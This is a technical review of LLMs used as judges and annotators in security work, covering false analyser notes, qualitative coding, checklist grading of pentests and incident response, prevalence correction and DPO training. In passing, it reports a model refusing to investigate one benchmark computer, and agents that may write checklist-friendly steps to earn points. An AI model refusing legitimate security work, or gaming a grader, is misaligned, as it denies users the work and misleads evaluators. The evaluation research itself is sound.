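A team could give the judge an analyser's output to weigh as evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how models handle such evidence when some of it is wrong.

They used pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and the other patched, and asked each model whether a function was vulnerable or safe. The same function could come with no notes from an analyser, all the true notes, only the true notes about operations the patch affected, or only true notes about other operations. Vulnerable functions could also come with a *false assurance* that the missing check was there, and patched functions with a *false alarm* that the new check was missing. One false assurance was that line 12 checked a value, when it only returned an error code.

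It is most useful to compare false notes with true notes about the same operations, because only the truth of the notes differs. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 such audits on 916 pairs, using 11 model configurations. The table shows the first four configurations they tried.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found, true notes → false assurance | Patched functions cleared, true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
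| DeepSeek chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| DeepSeek flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances made two of the models miss more vulnerabilities, although V4 Pro's result rests on only 29 functions and could be due to chance. False alarms made no model less accurate and clearly raised accuracy for two, apparently because the alarm led the model to look for the check and find it. Adding all the true notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

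Accuracy alone can hide this effect. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to be pushed further by a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers patched ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero. Before testing seven more models, Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction that A would be positive. Across those models, A averaged 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 percentage points, while false alarms moved them *away* from "vulnerable" by 6. Four of the seven models found significantly fewer vulnerabilities when given false assurances,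 with drops of 13 to 19 points.

The models seem to check alarms but accept assurances without checking them. DeepSeek chat disputed 80% of false alarms in its answers but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually spot both. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, which is worrying for a judge whose job is to dismiss false alarms.

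A statement that nothing is wrong may therefore be the riskiest part of an analyser's report to show a judge. Liu and Gao tested claims about particular checks, not a general "no findings", but a model could plausibly treat both as reasons to stop looking. Reports of no findings are often wrong. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, about 30% of the programs that Semgrep passed and 32% of those that CodeQL passed contained the weakness in question.

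Telling the judge to be careful does not reliably fix the problem. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised DeepSeek chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the functions used to develop the idea. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Removing the assurances did not help against false ones in the remaining notes, and it lowered the model's detection rate by 10 percentage points when the notes were true.

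Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model checked every note against the code, and a second call made the decision after seeing which notes the code contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, DeepSeek chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 78% to 84%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

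False alarms can still do damage when the code alone isn't enough to refute them. Lunghi and colleagues gave models analyser alerts while the models were writing web applications. The applications had to accept outside connections, which requires a setting that Semgrep flags as risky. The models removed this setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore advice that conflicted with the task. The alerts described the code correctly and were wrong only about what the applications needed. A judge could make the same mistake if it checks an alert against the code but not against the program's purpose.

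Liu and Gao took their correct answers from a dataset of patched vulnerabilities, so their percentages measure accuracy, not agreement with analysts. They also showed the models single functions, mostly with reasoning switched off. Anyone validating a judge that uses an analyser could measure the judge's agreement with human analysts both with and without the analyser's report, preferably including cases where the report is wrong.

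### Labelling what people write about security

Researchers who study how people find vulnerabilities often ask participants to explain their answers. They then label each explanation with its themes, called *codes*. This is slow, and at least two people normally do it.

Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, tested whether a model could replace a human annotator. They used 263 unpublished comments by computer science master's students who had looked for vulnerabilities in short pieces of code. Four annotators had each labelled about a quarter of the comments and reviewed another annotator's work.

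The next table gives each model's kappa with the human labels for nine yes-or-no codes, using the most detailed prompt.

| Code | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a variable or function | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mentions a line number | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Uses relevant keywords | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Relates to the specific vulnerability | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
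| Relates to security | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Mentions a possible exploit | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Found no vulnerability | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Is unsure | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Is unclear | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

GPT-5's labels were right about 74% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because most codes do not apply to most comments.

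The kappa between human annotators and reviewers was 0.97, well above even Qwen3-Max's. The reviewers could see the labels they were checking, so this figure probably overstates how well two people working separately would agree. The models' figures are also inflated, because they cover only comments on which the annotator and reviewer agreed.

More detailed prompts made little difference. With only the names of the codes, the four models' average kappa was 0.37. Adding definitions raised it to 0.42, though the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding the other annotators' labels as examples lowered it to 0.35. Explaining some easily confused pairs of comments brought it back to 0.42.

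Some of the trouble may come from the codes themselves. The example for "line number mentioned" is a comment that begins "In this line" and contains no number. A model that applied the definition literally would be marked wrong.

Each model also had to fill in a whole spreadsheet through a chat interface, and Camporese and colleagues dropped models that returned the wrong number of rows. With one version of the prompt, GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable or function. Giving the models one comment at a time might have prevented some of these errors.

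Nawathe, Kadthala and Chowdhury (2024) at the University of Maryland did give the models one item at a time in *Are LLMs Reliable for Qualitative Coding in Security?* The items were 273 tweets about using ChatGPT for security. Two people labelled the tweets in batches for sentiment, type of discussion and topic, and improved the written definitions after each batch. The table compares kappa with the first and final definitions. For the models, kappa measures agreement with the labels that the two people settled on.

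| Raters | Sentiment | Type of discussion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.55 → 0.95 | 0.43 → 0.88 | 0.48 → 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 → 0.51 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.29 → 0.31 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.35 → 0.44 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.29 → 0.26 |

Agreement between the two people nearly doubled, while the models barely improved. The people discussed their disagreements after every batch, and much of what they learned may never have been added to the written definitions. Alternatively, the later tweets may have been easier. The paper says the models labelled the same batches, but GPT-4o mini's final sentiment score of 71% is impossible for a batch of 33 tweets, so the comparison may not be exact.

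Nawathe and colleagues conclude that large models can be "reasonably reliable" with a mature set of definitions, whereas Camporese and colleagues call their own result negative. But GPT-4o mini's final kappas in the Nawathe study averaged 0.43, below the averages for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max in the later Camporese study, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

The two studies use different standards. Nawathe and colleagues cite 0.40 as the lowest acceptable kappa, and GPT-4o mini passed it on two of the three categories. Camporese and colleagues asked whether a model could take over an annotator's job, with 0.97 as the comparison. The two groups largely agree on what to do in practice. Both want people to stay involved, although Nawathe and colleagues would let a model label the rest of a large dataset once it had agreed with people well enough on a sample.

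All of these models are now out of date. Liu and Gao had Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro label 80 answers from their experiment. The two models had a kappa of 0.82 on whether an answer rejected a false note, but only 0.52 on the vaguer question of whether it had checked the notes at all. One of the researchers independently labelled 20 of the answers and agreed with both models on every one. This human check was very small, and it used text written by models, which may be easier to label than a student's hurried comment.

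## Grading open-ended security work: expert preferences, reference documents and checklists

A report on a break-in can correctly explain how the attacker got in but miss what they left behind and be vague about how to clean up. A single label, such as "secure", can't describe such mixed work, so researchers ask which of two answers is better, or divide the work into small items and grade each one. AI judges have agreed closely with experts in both kinds of test, but mostly where other experts had first collected the relevant facts or written a detailed checklist.

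### Which of two answers is better

CyberPal 2.0 is a family of small security models that IBM trained for companies to run on their own computers. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) compares its answers with those of other models on 115 open-ended questions written by thirty security experts. The experts wrote 16 to 20 questions on each of six subjects, including network security, threat intelligence and the risk of running particular commands.

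The judge, OpenAI's o3, compared two answers to a question, mainly on accuracy but also on helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and completeness. It could choose either answer, a tie or "both bad". It matched the experts' preferences in 80% of cases, and in over 90% when it also received documents containing the information needed to answer the question.

Judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so Levi and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. The preferred answer earned three points, and a tie earned each answer one. If o3 chose the first answer both times, each model got three points, so neither gained an advantage. Swapping the order makes the comparison of models fairer, but Levi and colleagues do not explain how they counted ties and reversals when they calculated agreement with the experts.

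They also do not report how many comparisons the experts labelled. If it was one per question, the 95% intervals would run from about 72% to 86% without documents and from 84% to 95% with them. They do not report how often the experts agreed with each other either. If two experts prefer the same answer only 85% of the time, o3's agreement with the experts was already close to that without documents.

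Agreement is also easier to reach if one model nearly always wins. When given the reference documents, o3 preferred CyberPal's answers by a large margin in every subject. If the experts had preferred CyberPal's answers in 80% of the pairs they labelled, a judge that always chose CyberPal would have matched o3's 80% agreement without reading the answers. The researchers all work for IBM and were evaluating IBM's models, which is another reason to publish the experts' individual choices.

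### What the documents supply, and what they cost

Reference documents give a judge facts to check answers against, roughly as a CVE description does when the judge is checking reported flaws. If two answers attribute the same attack to different hacking groups, a judge that can't recall the attack may choose the better-written one. With a report on the attack, it can look up the group. The judge still has to decide whether a long, complete answer is better than a short one that leaves something out.

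Some of the improvement may instead come from who chose the documents. The thirty experts in the agreement check were apparently the same thirty who wrote the questions. If they also chose the documents, their choices would have shown o3 which facts they considered important. Repeating the check with documents chosen by other experts would show how much this contributed to the improvement.

Levi and colleagues don't report how long the selection took. At 20 minutes per question, 115 questions would take about 38 hours. A fixed test needs this work only once, because the same documents can be used to compare any number of models. But a team that grades answers to new questions every day would have to select documents for each one, and an expert who has found all the relevant information could probably answer the question themselves.

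Searching for reference documents automatically would take less work than selecting them carefully. Levi and colleagues used automatic search to prepare CyberPal's training data. A model wrote two search queries, and the system kept up to two results for each. They did not summarise the results, because automatic summaries often left out critical details. They also kept the number of documents small, partly because models tend to miss information in the middle of a long input. However, they did not test how closely o3 agreed with experts when it was given documents found this way, so the figure of over 90% applies only to carefully selected documents.

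### When both answers are accurate

Malware analysts often have to explain what a script does, and models can now write these summaries. *Evaluating LLM Judges in Cybersecurity Script Analysis* uses more than 1,000 clean and malicious scripts with summaries prepared by experts. Several LLM judges graded a model's summaries against the experts' versions, and human experts then assessed the judges' evaluations. The researchers also examined whether judges favoured their own output and how the prompt affected their grading.

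Approval of this kind is easier to win than independent agreement, because the experts had already read the judges' verdicts.

*AutoMalDesc* (2025) compared two versions of a model, each of which summarised about 215 scripts. Human annotators chose the better summary, or declared a tie, without knowing which version had written which. Separately, six models acting as judges compared the same kind of summaries, but they had to choose one.

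| Evaluator | Preferred version 1 | Preferred version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 46.3% | 44.9% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The human percentages work out at 99 choices for version 1, 96 for version 2 and 19 ties, which is hardly a preference. (Elsewhere the paper gives 54, 53 and nine, also practically a draw.) The researchers note that three of the six judges agreed with the people in preferring version 1, but with 215 pairs, a judge choosing at random would usually fall between 43% and 57%, as all six models did.

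As with Semgrep and its reviewers, similar totals don't show that the raters agreed on individual items anyway.

The annotators' reasons were mostly about style. In about half of the cases, they found the two summaries similar and both accurate. Version 2 was easier to read, but it sometimes exaggerated, calling scripts "formidable threats" and overstating the risk of harmless ones. Version 1 gave more technical detail, which a malware analyst might want, while a manager might prefer the more readable version. The judges were told to reward both technical precision and natural language, but not which should count more. To get closer agreement on such pairs, researchers would first have to decide who the summary is for.

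### A checklist for penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A tester who gets in but touches machines the client excluded has done bad work, so a grader has to look at more than the outcome. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could grade the whole process using a checklist that experienced testers had helped write.

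The checklist is a tree that divides the quality of the whole test into narrower requirements until each one is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent stayed away from a particular machine. The questions cover whether the agent reached its goals, how discreetly it worked and how thorough it was. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

An AI agent running on GPT-4.1 carried out three tests on a practice network, averaging 138 tool calls per test. The judges received one question at a time and could search the record of what the agent had done. Of the 13 models used as judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the human experts. It gave the same answer as they did on 85% of questions and had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random answers. All these models are now old, but the differences between types of question are still instructive.

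| Judge (F1 score) | All questions | Goals | Discretion | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first overall because most of the questions were about goals. GPT-4.1 would have been the better choice for a client who cared mainly about discretion, but it graded its own work. There were only three tests, so the scores for discretion and thoroughness may also depend on a few questions.

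These scores count every question equally, but the agent's final grade gives some questions more weight than others. If a branch contains two questions with weights of 4 and 1, misjudging the first changes the branch's score by 80 percentage points, and misjudging the second changes it by 20. A judge that is right on 85% of the questions could therefore give a final grade that is almost correct or badly wrong, depending on which questions it misjudges.

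Some judges applied requirements that weren't in the questions. One question was whether the agent had avoided repeating scans. Claude Sonnet 4 answered "no" on the grounds that the agent had scanned too little, which another question already covered, so the agent lost marks twice for the same thing. Some models also applied a ban on one way of obtaining passwords to a different method, because they used the term for the banned method more broadly than testers do. Caldwell and colleagues fixed both problems by making the questions more specific. They report that F1 scores improved, but not by how much.

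Clearer wording does not help when a judge checks too little of the record. One account was off limits to the agent, and several open-weight models checked only a handful of the agent's actions before concluding that it had left the account alone. The better models searched the whole record, which a judge must do to establish that something never happened.

Caldwell and colleagues treated the human grades as correct because similarly skilled graders had not disagreed about the same test. They don't report how many gradings they compared, and the experts who graded the tests had also helped write the questions. A tester from another company might define unnecessary network traffic differently.

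The savings are still large. The paper's cost comparison implies that a person costs about $94 per test (47 minutes at $120 an hour). Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $9 per test and Claude 3.5 Haiku cost 82 cents. These figures exclude the cost of writing the checklist, so the savings depend on using it for many tests.

### Grading incident response

The highest agreement on open-ended work comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*. They staged attacks on ten computers and gave AI agents a copy of each disk and alerts from a security product. The agents had to work out what had happened and write a cleanup plan.

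The researchers had staged the attacks, so they knew what there was to find. Security experts turned this knowledge into 280 checkpoints, each covering something a good report should contain. At each checkpoint, a report could earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause) and up to two more for a correct and complete fix.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded every report, and the researchers averaged the three scores. One security expert graded 60 randomly chosen checkpoints, with ten agent runs for each, without seeing the models' scores. The expert's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the models' averages, and the mean difference between them was only 0.15 points.

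Agreement was much lower in Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. In that study, models searched computer logs for signs of an attack and explained their findings. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a description of the real attack.

| | Wang and colleagues | Anand and colleagues |
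|---|---|---|
| What the judge grades | One checkpoint at a time | A whole explanation |
| Scale | 0 to 3 for detection, 0 to 2 for planning | 1 to 5 |
| Judge | Average of three models | One model |
| Human raters | One expert | Two of the researchers |
| Size of the check | 60 checkpoints, ten runs each | 30 explanations |
| Weighted kappa, judge and humans | 0.94 | 0.575 |
| Weighted kappa between humans | Not measured | 0.409 |
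| Scores within one point | 98% | 93.3% |
| Judge's average score | Slightly below the expert's | 0.2 points below the humans' |

The 93.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that gave every explanation a 4 would be within one point of any human rating from 3 to 5. Anand and colleagues rated explanations only where the model had correctly identified an attack, so most explanations were fairly good. The average rating was between 3.8 and 4.6 on all four kinds of task.

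Such similar ratings also tend to lower kappa, and the *SecRespond* reports varied much more. If an agent never mentioned a malicious file, both the judge and the expert could easily give it zero. So some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.575 probably comes from the items being graded rather than from the judges.

Gemini's kappa with the human consensus (0.575) was higher than the two humans' kappa with each other (0.409), but agreement with a consensus is not directly comparable with agreement between individuals, and 30 explanations are too few for a precise comparison. The average difference of 0.2 points is small and won't change the models' ranking if it is the same for every model, but it would matter to a team that accepted only explanations rated 4 or higher.

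### Using several judges

Any two of the *SecRespond* judges gave the same score at 72% to 75% of the checkpoints. They differed mainly in strictness, with GPT-5.4 Pro giving the lowest scores. None clearly favoured models from its own company. Averaging the judges' scores keeps one strict judge from deciding the result, but it cannot remove a tendency they share. Their average was still a little below the expert's score.

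An average also hides how often the judges disagreed. The pairwise figures imply that all three gave the same score at between 60% and 72% of the checkpoints. At the rest, an average of 2 might mean one judge gave full marks and another only one point. Publishing each judge's scores would let readers see which checkpoints were ambiguous.

Cohen, Agmon and colleagues (2024), in *LISAA*, used AI judges to grade chatbots' answers to people who unknowingly asked for something unsafe, such as how to turn off reminders to change a password. An unsafe answer scored 1, or 2 if it came with a warning, and a refusal with a clear warning scored 3. To choose the judges, they compared every group of at least three unrelated models and kept the group whose members agreed with each other most, which had one model each from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. The majority decided each score.

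The researchers then compared these judges with three student interns who had scored 90 answers. Each judge's scores put the answers in nearly the same order as the interns' did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. The judges' correlations with each other were slightly higher, at 0.91 to 0.96. Shared mistakes could explain the difference, and choosing judges for their agreement makes such mistakes more likely. Luck also plays a part, because 63 candidate models can form 39,711 groups of three before related models are ruled out. For both reasons, the comparison with people was essential. The interns' agreement with each other is not a useful baseline, because they discussed their differences first and then disagreed on only one answer.

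Running the same judge several times seems to help less than using different judges, because a model that misinterprets a question will probably do so again. Caldwell and colleagues graded every penetration test five times with each model, found little variation, and concluded that a majority vote among repeated runs would change little.

### Decisions made before the grading

An expert who grades an incident report from scratch has to work out what happened on the computer, which findings matter and how much evidence is enough. In *SecRespond*, experts made most of these decisions when they wrote the checkpoints, so the judges and the blind expert only had to decide whether a report met them.

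Grading an investigation seems to be much easier than doing one. As an agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest planning score of the 23 models tested and the second-lowest detection score. As a judge, it agreed with the other two judges about as often as they agreed with each other. Similarly, several cheap models in *PentestJudge* graded penetration tests by the more expensive GPT-4.1 fairly well.

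But a checklist does not guarantee high agreement, since the best judge in *PentestJudge* differed from the experts on 15% of questions. Those judges had to search a long record and interpret professional terms, whereas the *SecRespond* judges read finished reports and looked for specific findings. A checklist probably helps most when each item is concrete and easy to find. None of these studies directly measured how a checklist affects agreement. To measure this, researchers could have the same experts and judges grade the same reports twice, once with the checklist and once with a single overall score.

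An expert who uses the same checklist as the judge cannot show that the checklist rewards the right things. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the agents general advice from an incident response team, including templates for reports and clean-up plans. GPT-5.4's planning score on one computer rose from 26% to 83%. Its plans may have improved that much, or the templates may have prompted it to write down steps that earn points. The blind expert would have awarded those points either way. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to carry out the plans and check whether the computers were clean.

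A checklist for a staged attack can also be nearly complete, because its authors know what the attacker did. Nobody has such a checklist for a newly compromised server. The kappa of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that the judges can score this benchmark, but weak evidence that they could grade a report on a real incident.

Some scoring decisions don't involve the judges, so even perfect agreement between the judges and the expert would not reveal the effect of those decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate one of the ten computers, and Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine. This gave it a detection score of 79.0%, the highest of any model. Counting the refusal as zero would have lowered the score to 71.1% and put the model eighth.

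One expert's grades also can't show how strictly another would have applied the checkpoints. Two specialists may agree that a report found a malicious file but disagree about whether it gave enough evidence or whether the clean-up plan was complete. Grading ten runs per checkpoint does not make up for having only one expert. *Evaluating LLMs as a Bridge Between Cyber Threats and Business Risk* (Aguilar, 2026) likewise used one independent analyst alongside an AI scorer to grade a model's work on incident reports. Having two more experts grade the same 60 *SecRespond* checkpoints would provide a human baseline with fairly little work.

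## Using expert labels to correct, train and limit a judge

A team can use expert labels to correct a judge's totals, change its future verdicts, or decide which verdicts an analyst has to check, as well as to measure how often the judge is wrong. Correcting the totals takes only simple arithmetic, but it helps less often than one might expect. Hardly any published work has trained a security judge on analysts' preferences.

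### Correcting the totals

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 vulnerability reports and marks 300 as real. Some of the 300 are false alarms, and some of the 700 it rejected are real flaws. If experts have measured how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the team can estimate how many of the 1,000 reports describe real flaws.

The calculation needs two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of real flaws that the judge marks as real, and *specificity* is the share of false reports that it rejects. If θ is the true share of real flaws, the judge will mark this share of all reports as real:

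p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the real flaws it catches, and the second is the false reports it lets through. Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed for medical tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.80 and 30% of reports marked as real, the true share of real flaws, θ, is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 143 of the 1,000 reports. The judge would correctly accept about 129 of these and wrongly accept about 171 of the 857 false reports, 300 in total. The correction does not show which of those 300 are false, so it is useful for planning or research but not for sorting individual reports.

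The raw total can also be too low. This judge's false alarms and missed flaws cancel out when two-thirds of the reports are real, and above that share it marks too few as real. A raw total can therefore be right by chance, as Semgrep's nearly was in the study by Firouzi and Ghafari.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the judged items and the expert labels. If experts had measured the example's error rates on 100 real flaws and 100 false reports, the interval would run from about 2% to 24%. Running the judge on a million reports would narrow it only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity from only 100 false reports.

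Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the expert labels unevenly. The best ratio of false reports to real flaws is roughly

(1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

which is 3.3 here. Labelling 153 false reports and 47 real flaws would make the interval about a seventh narrower. The difficulty is that nobody knows which reports are false until an expert has checked them. A team could use old, settled cases, provided the judge makes mistakes on them as often as on new ones.

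### When the experts are better off without the judge

A random sample is simpler. Suppose experts and the judge both label 200 randomly chosen reports, and the judge alone labels another 1,000. The team can then estimate the share of reports that describe real flaws in several ways. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Rogan and Gladen's correction with *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which takes the judge's share on the 1,000 reports and subtracts the amount by which the judge's share exceeded the experts' on the 200. A refined version, PPI++, starts with the experts' share and uses the judge's verdicts to adjust it, giving them less weight if the judge is weak. The paper's formulas give these margins for the example.

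| Method | 95% margin around 14% |
|---|---|
| The experts' 200 labels alone | ±4.8 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±8.7 points |
| PPI | ±6.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 points |

Two of the three methods give less precise estimates than the expert labels alone, and PPI++ is only slightly more precise. Lee and colleagues found similar limits for Rogan and Gladen's correction. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the judge to help, even if it can read an unlimited number of items. When both are 90%, it helps only if the true share of positives is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven models Lee and colleagues tested as judges of chatbot conversations was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier test.

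Rogan and Gladen's correction is more useful when a team wants to reuse old labels. If 30% of next month's reports are real, the judge will mark 41% as real, and the correction will turn this into exactly 30% without new labels. PPI would subtract last month's surplus of 16 points and give 25%, while last month's expert labels alone would still give 14%.

### When the error rates change

The correction still works when the share of real flaws changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. If the next batch comes from a scanner that writes more convincing false reports, the judge's specificity might fall from 0.80 to 0.70. The judge would then mark 30% of the reports as real even if all were false, and a team using the old specificity would estimate that 14% were real.

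Such errors shift the estimate more when the judge is weak. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. In the example J is 0.7, and misjudging the specificity by one point shifts the estimate by about 1.2 points. If J were 0.1, the same mistake would shift it by nearly nine points. When J is zero, the judge accepts real and false reports equally often, and no correction is possible.

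*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's J can differ greatly between the systems it evaluates. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying one set of error rates to both models could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model. By the same logic, a team that uses one judge to compare two vulnerability scanners should have experts label findings from both.

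The formula can also give impossible answers. If the example's judge marked only 15% of reports as real, the corrected share would be −7%. A clearly negative estimate suggests that the measured specificity does not apply to the new items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, used a model with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The study set negative estimates to zero and computed its intervals by resampling both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times, which is a sensible way to include both kinds of uncertainty.

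All these methods treat the experts' labels as correct. But experts often disagree about severity, so the corrected figure estimates how many flaws these particular experts would call critical, and another group might have given a different number.

### Changing the instructions

To change individual verdicts, a team has to change the judge itself. The easiest way is to read the disagreements and rewrite the rubric. Caldwell and colleagues fixed two recurring mistakes in grading penetration tests this way, but better definitions hardly improved the models in Nawathe and colleagues' study. A revised rubric also needs testing on fresh items, because the team used the old ones to revise it.

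OpenAI has built a version of this into Codex Security, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities in a customer's code. The agent first writes a *threat model*, a description of what the program does, what it trusts and where it is exposed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at the product's launch in March that this description includes details such as which parts of the program let users upload data. The agent then uses the threat model to find and rank flaws.

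According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, when a user changes how critical a finding is, Codex Security can use that feedback to refine the threat model for later scans. Users can also edit the threat model directly. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* advises them to match it to their architecture, trust boundaries and business context, and OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends editing it first when findings turn up in the wrong places. OpenAI describes this as changing the context for future scans and does not mention retraining the underlying model on a customer's feedback.

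OpenAI reports that findings rated too severe became more than 90% less common during the beta, and that false positives fell by more than 50%. It does not publish the starting rates, explain who decided that a severity was too high, or separate the effect of user feedback from its other changes. It also doesn't report how often the agent now rates a flaw too low, which matters because an agent that moved every finding down a level would also have fewer inflated ratings.

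### Reusing old corrections

Another option is to store each expert correction and show it to the model when a similar case comes up. This is a form of *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. Firouzi and Ghafari propose such a system for writing secure code and finding vulnerabilities. Few of the systems in the 2025 studies they surveyed used retrieval. Those that did mostly used fixed sources such as CVE databases, and none updated its collection with human feedback.

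They have not yet tested their proposed design. One of their results suggests that the stored comments should be specific. When GPT-4o criticised its own code by naming a function or line and the exact change needed, 64% of the resulting programs were secure, compared with 56% after general advice such as "sanitize inputs". But specific criticism may have been easier to write for easier tasks, which could explain the difference.

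A stored correction can also mislead the judge. An analyst might lower a flaw's rating because only administrators can reach the affected page. If the system retrieves that correction for a similar flaw on a public page, the judge could repeat the low rating even though the analyst's reason doesn't apply. Storing the reason with the rating would make this mistake easier to avoid.

### Training on analysts' choices

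Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains it to reproduce good answers. Dixit et al. and Pan et al. did this with NVD ratings, and their models then agreed more closely with the NVD's analysts. But this method doesn't show a model what is wrong with a bad answer.

*Preference optimisation* uses pairs of answers instead. Suppose an analyst reads two assessments of the same flaw, one rating it medium and the other critical, and prefers the first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, learns from this choice as follows.

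1. It keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training, called the reference model.
2. For each answer, it calculates how much more likely the current model is to write that answer than the reference model is: gain = log(current probability / reference probability).
3. It subtracts the rejected answer's gain from the preferred answer's gain and multiplies the difference by a constant, β.
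4. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's predicted probability that the analyst would choose the preferred answer.
5. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred − gain of rejected))

At the start, both gains are zero and the predicted probability is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of the "medium" assessment and halves that of the "critical" one, the gains become 0.69 and −0.69. With β at 0.5, the predicted probability rises to two-thirds and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to the reference. In *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues average each gain over the words and word fragments in the answer, so that the answer's length matters less.

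Each pair records only which answer was better. Both answers may be wrong, and the pair omits the analyst's reason unless one of the answers includes it.

The preference-trained security models that Li and colleagues discuss learned from model-written text rather than analysts' choices. For R2Vul, a stronger model wrote the preferred answers after it was told correctly whether the code was vulnerable, and the rejected answers after it was told the opposite. ReVD also used explanations written by a model that was given information about the flaw. Both were trained to detect vulnerabilities, not to rate their severity.

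In the VULPO study, Li and colleagues compared several training methods on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often each version both found the recorded flaw in the vulnerable code and recognised that the patched code no longer had it.

| Training | Both versions right |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered explanations | 15.0% |
| DPO | 16.9% |
| R2Vul's method | 5.4% |
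| ReVD's method | 4.6% |
| VULPO | 22.6% |

When Li and colleagues tested R2Vul's and ReVD's methods, both made the small model worse. They had to reconstruct part of ReVD's method, so the original might have done better. They attribute the results to the training examples, which a stronger model wrote after seeing the answer. In their view, the small model learned to write equally confident explanations without that information, so it made things up.

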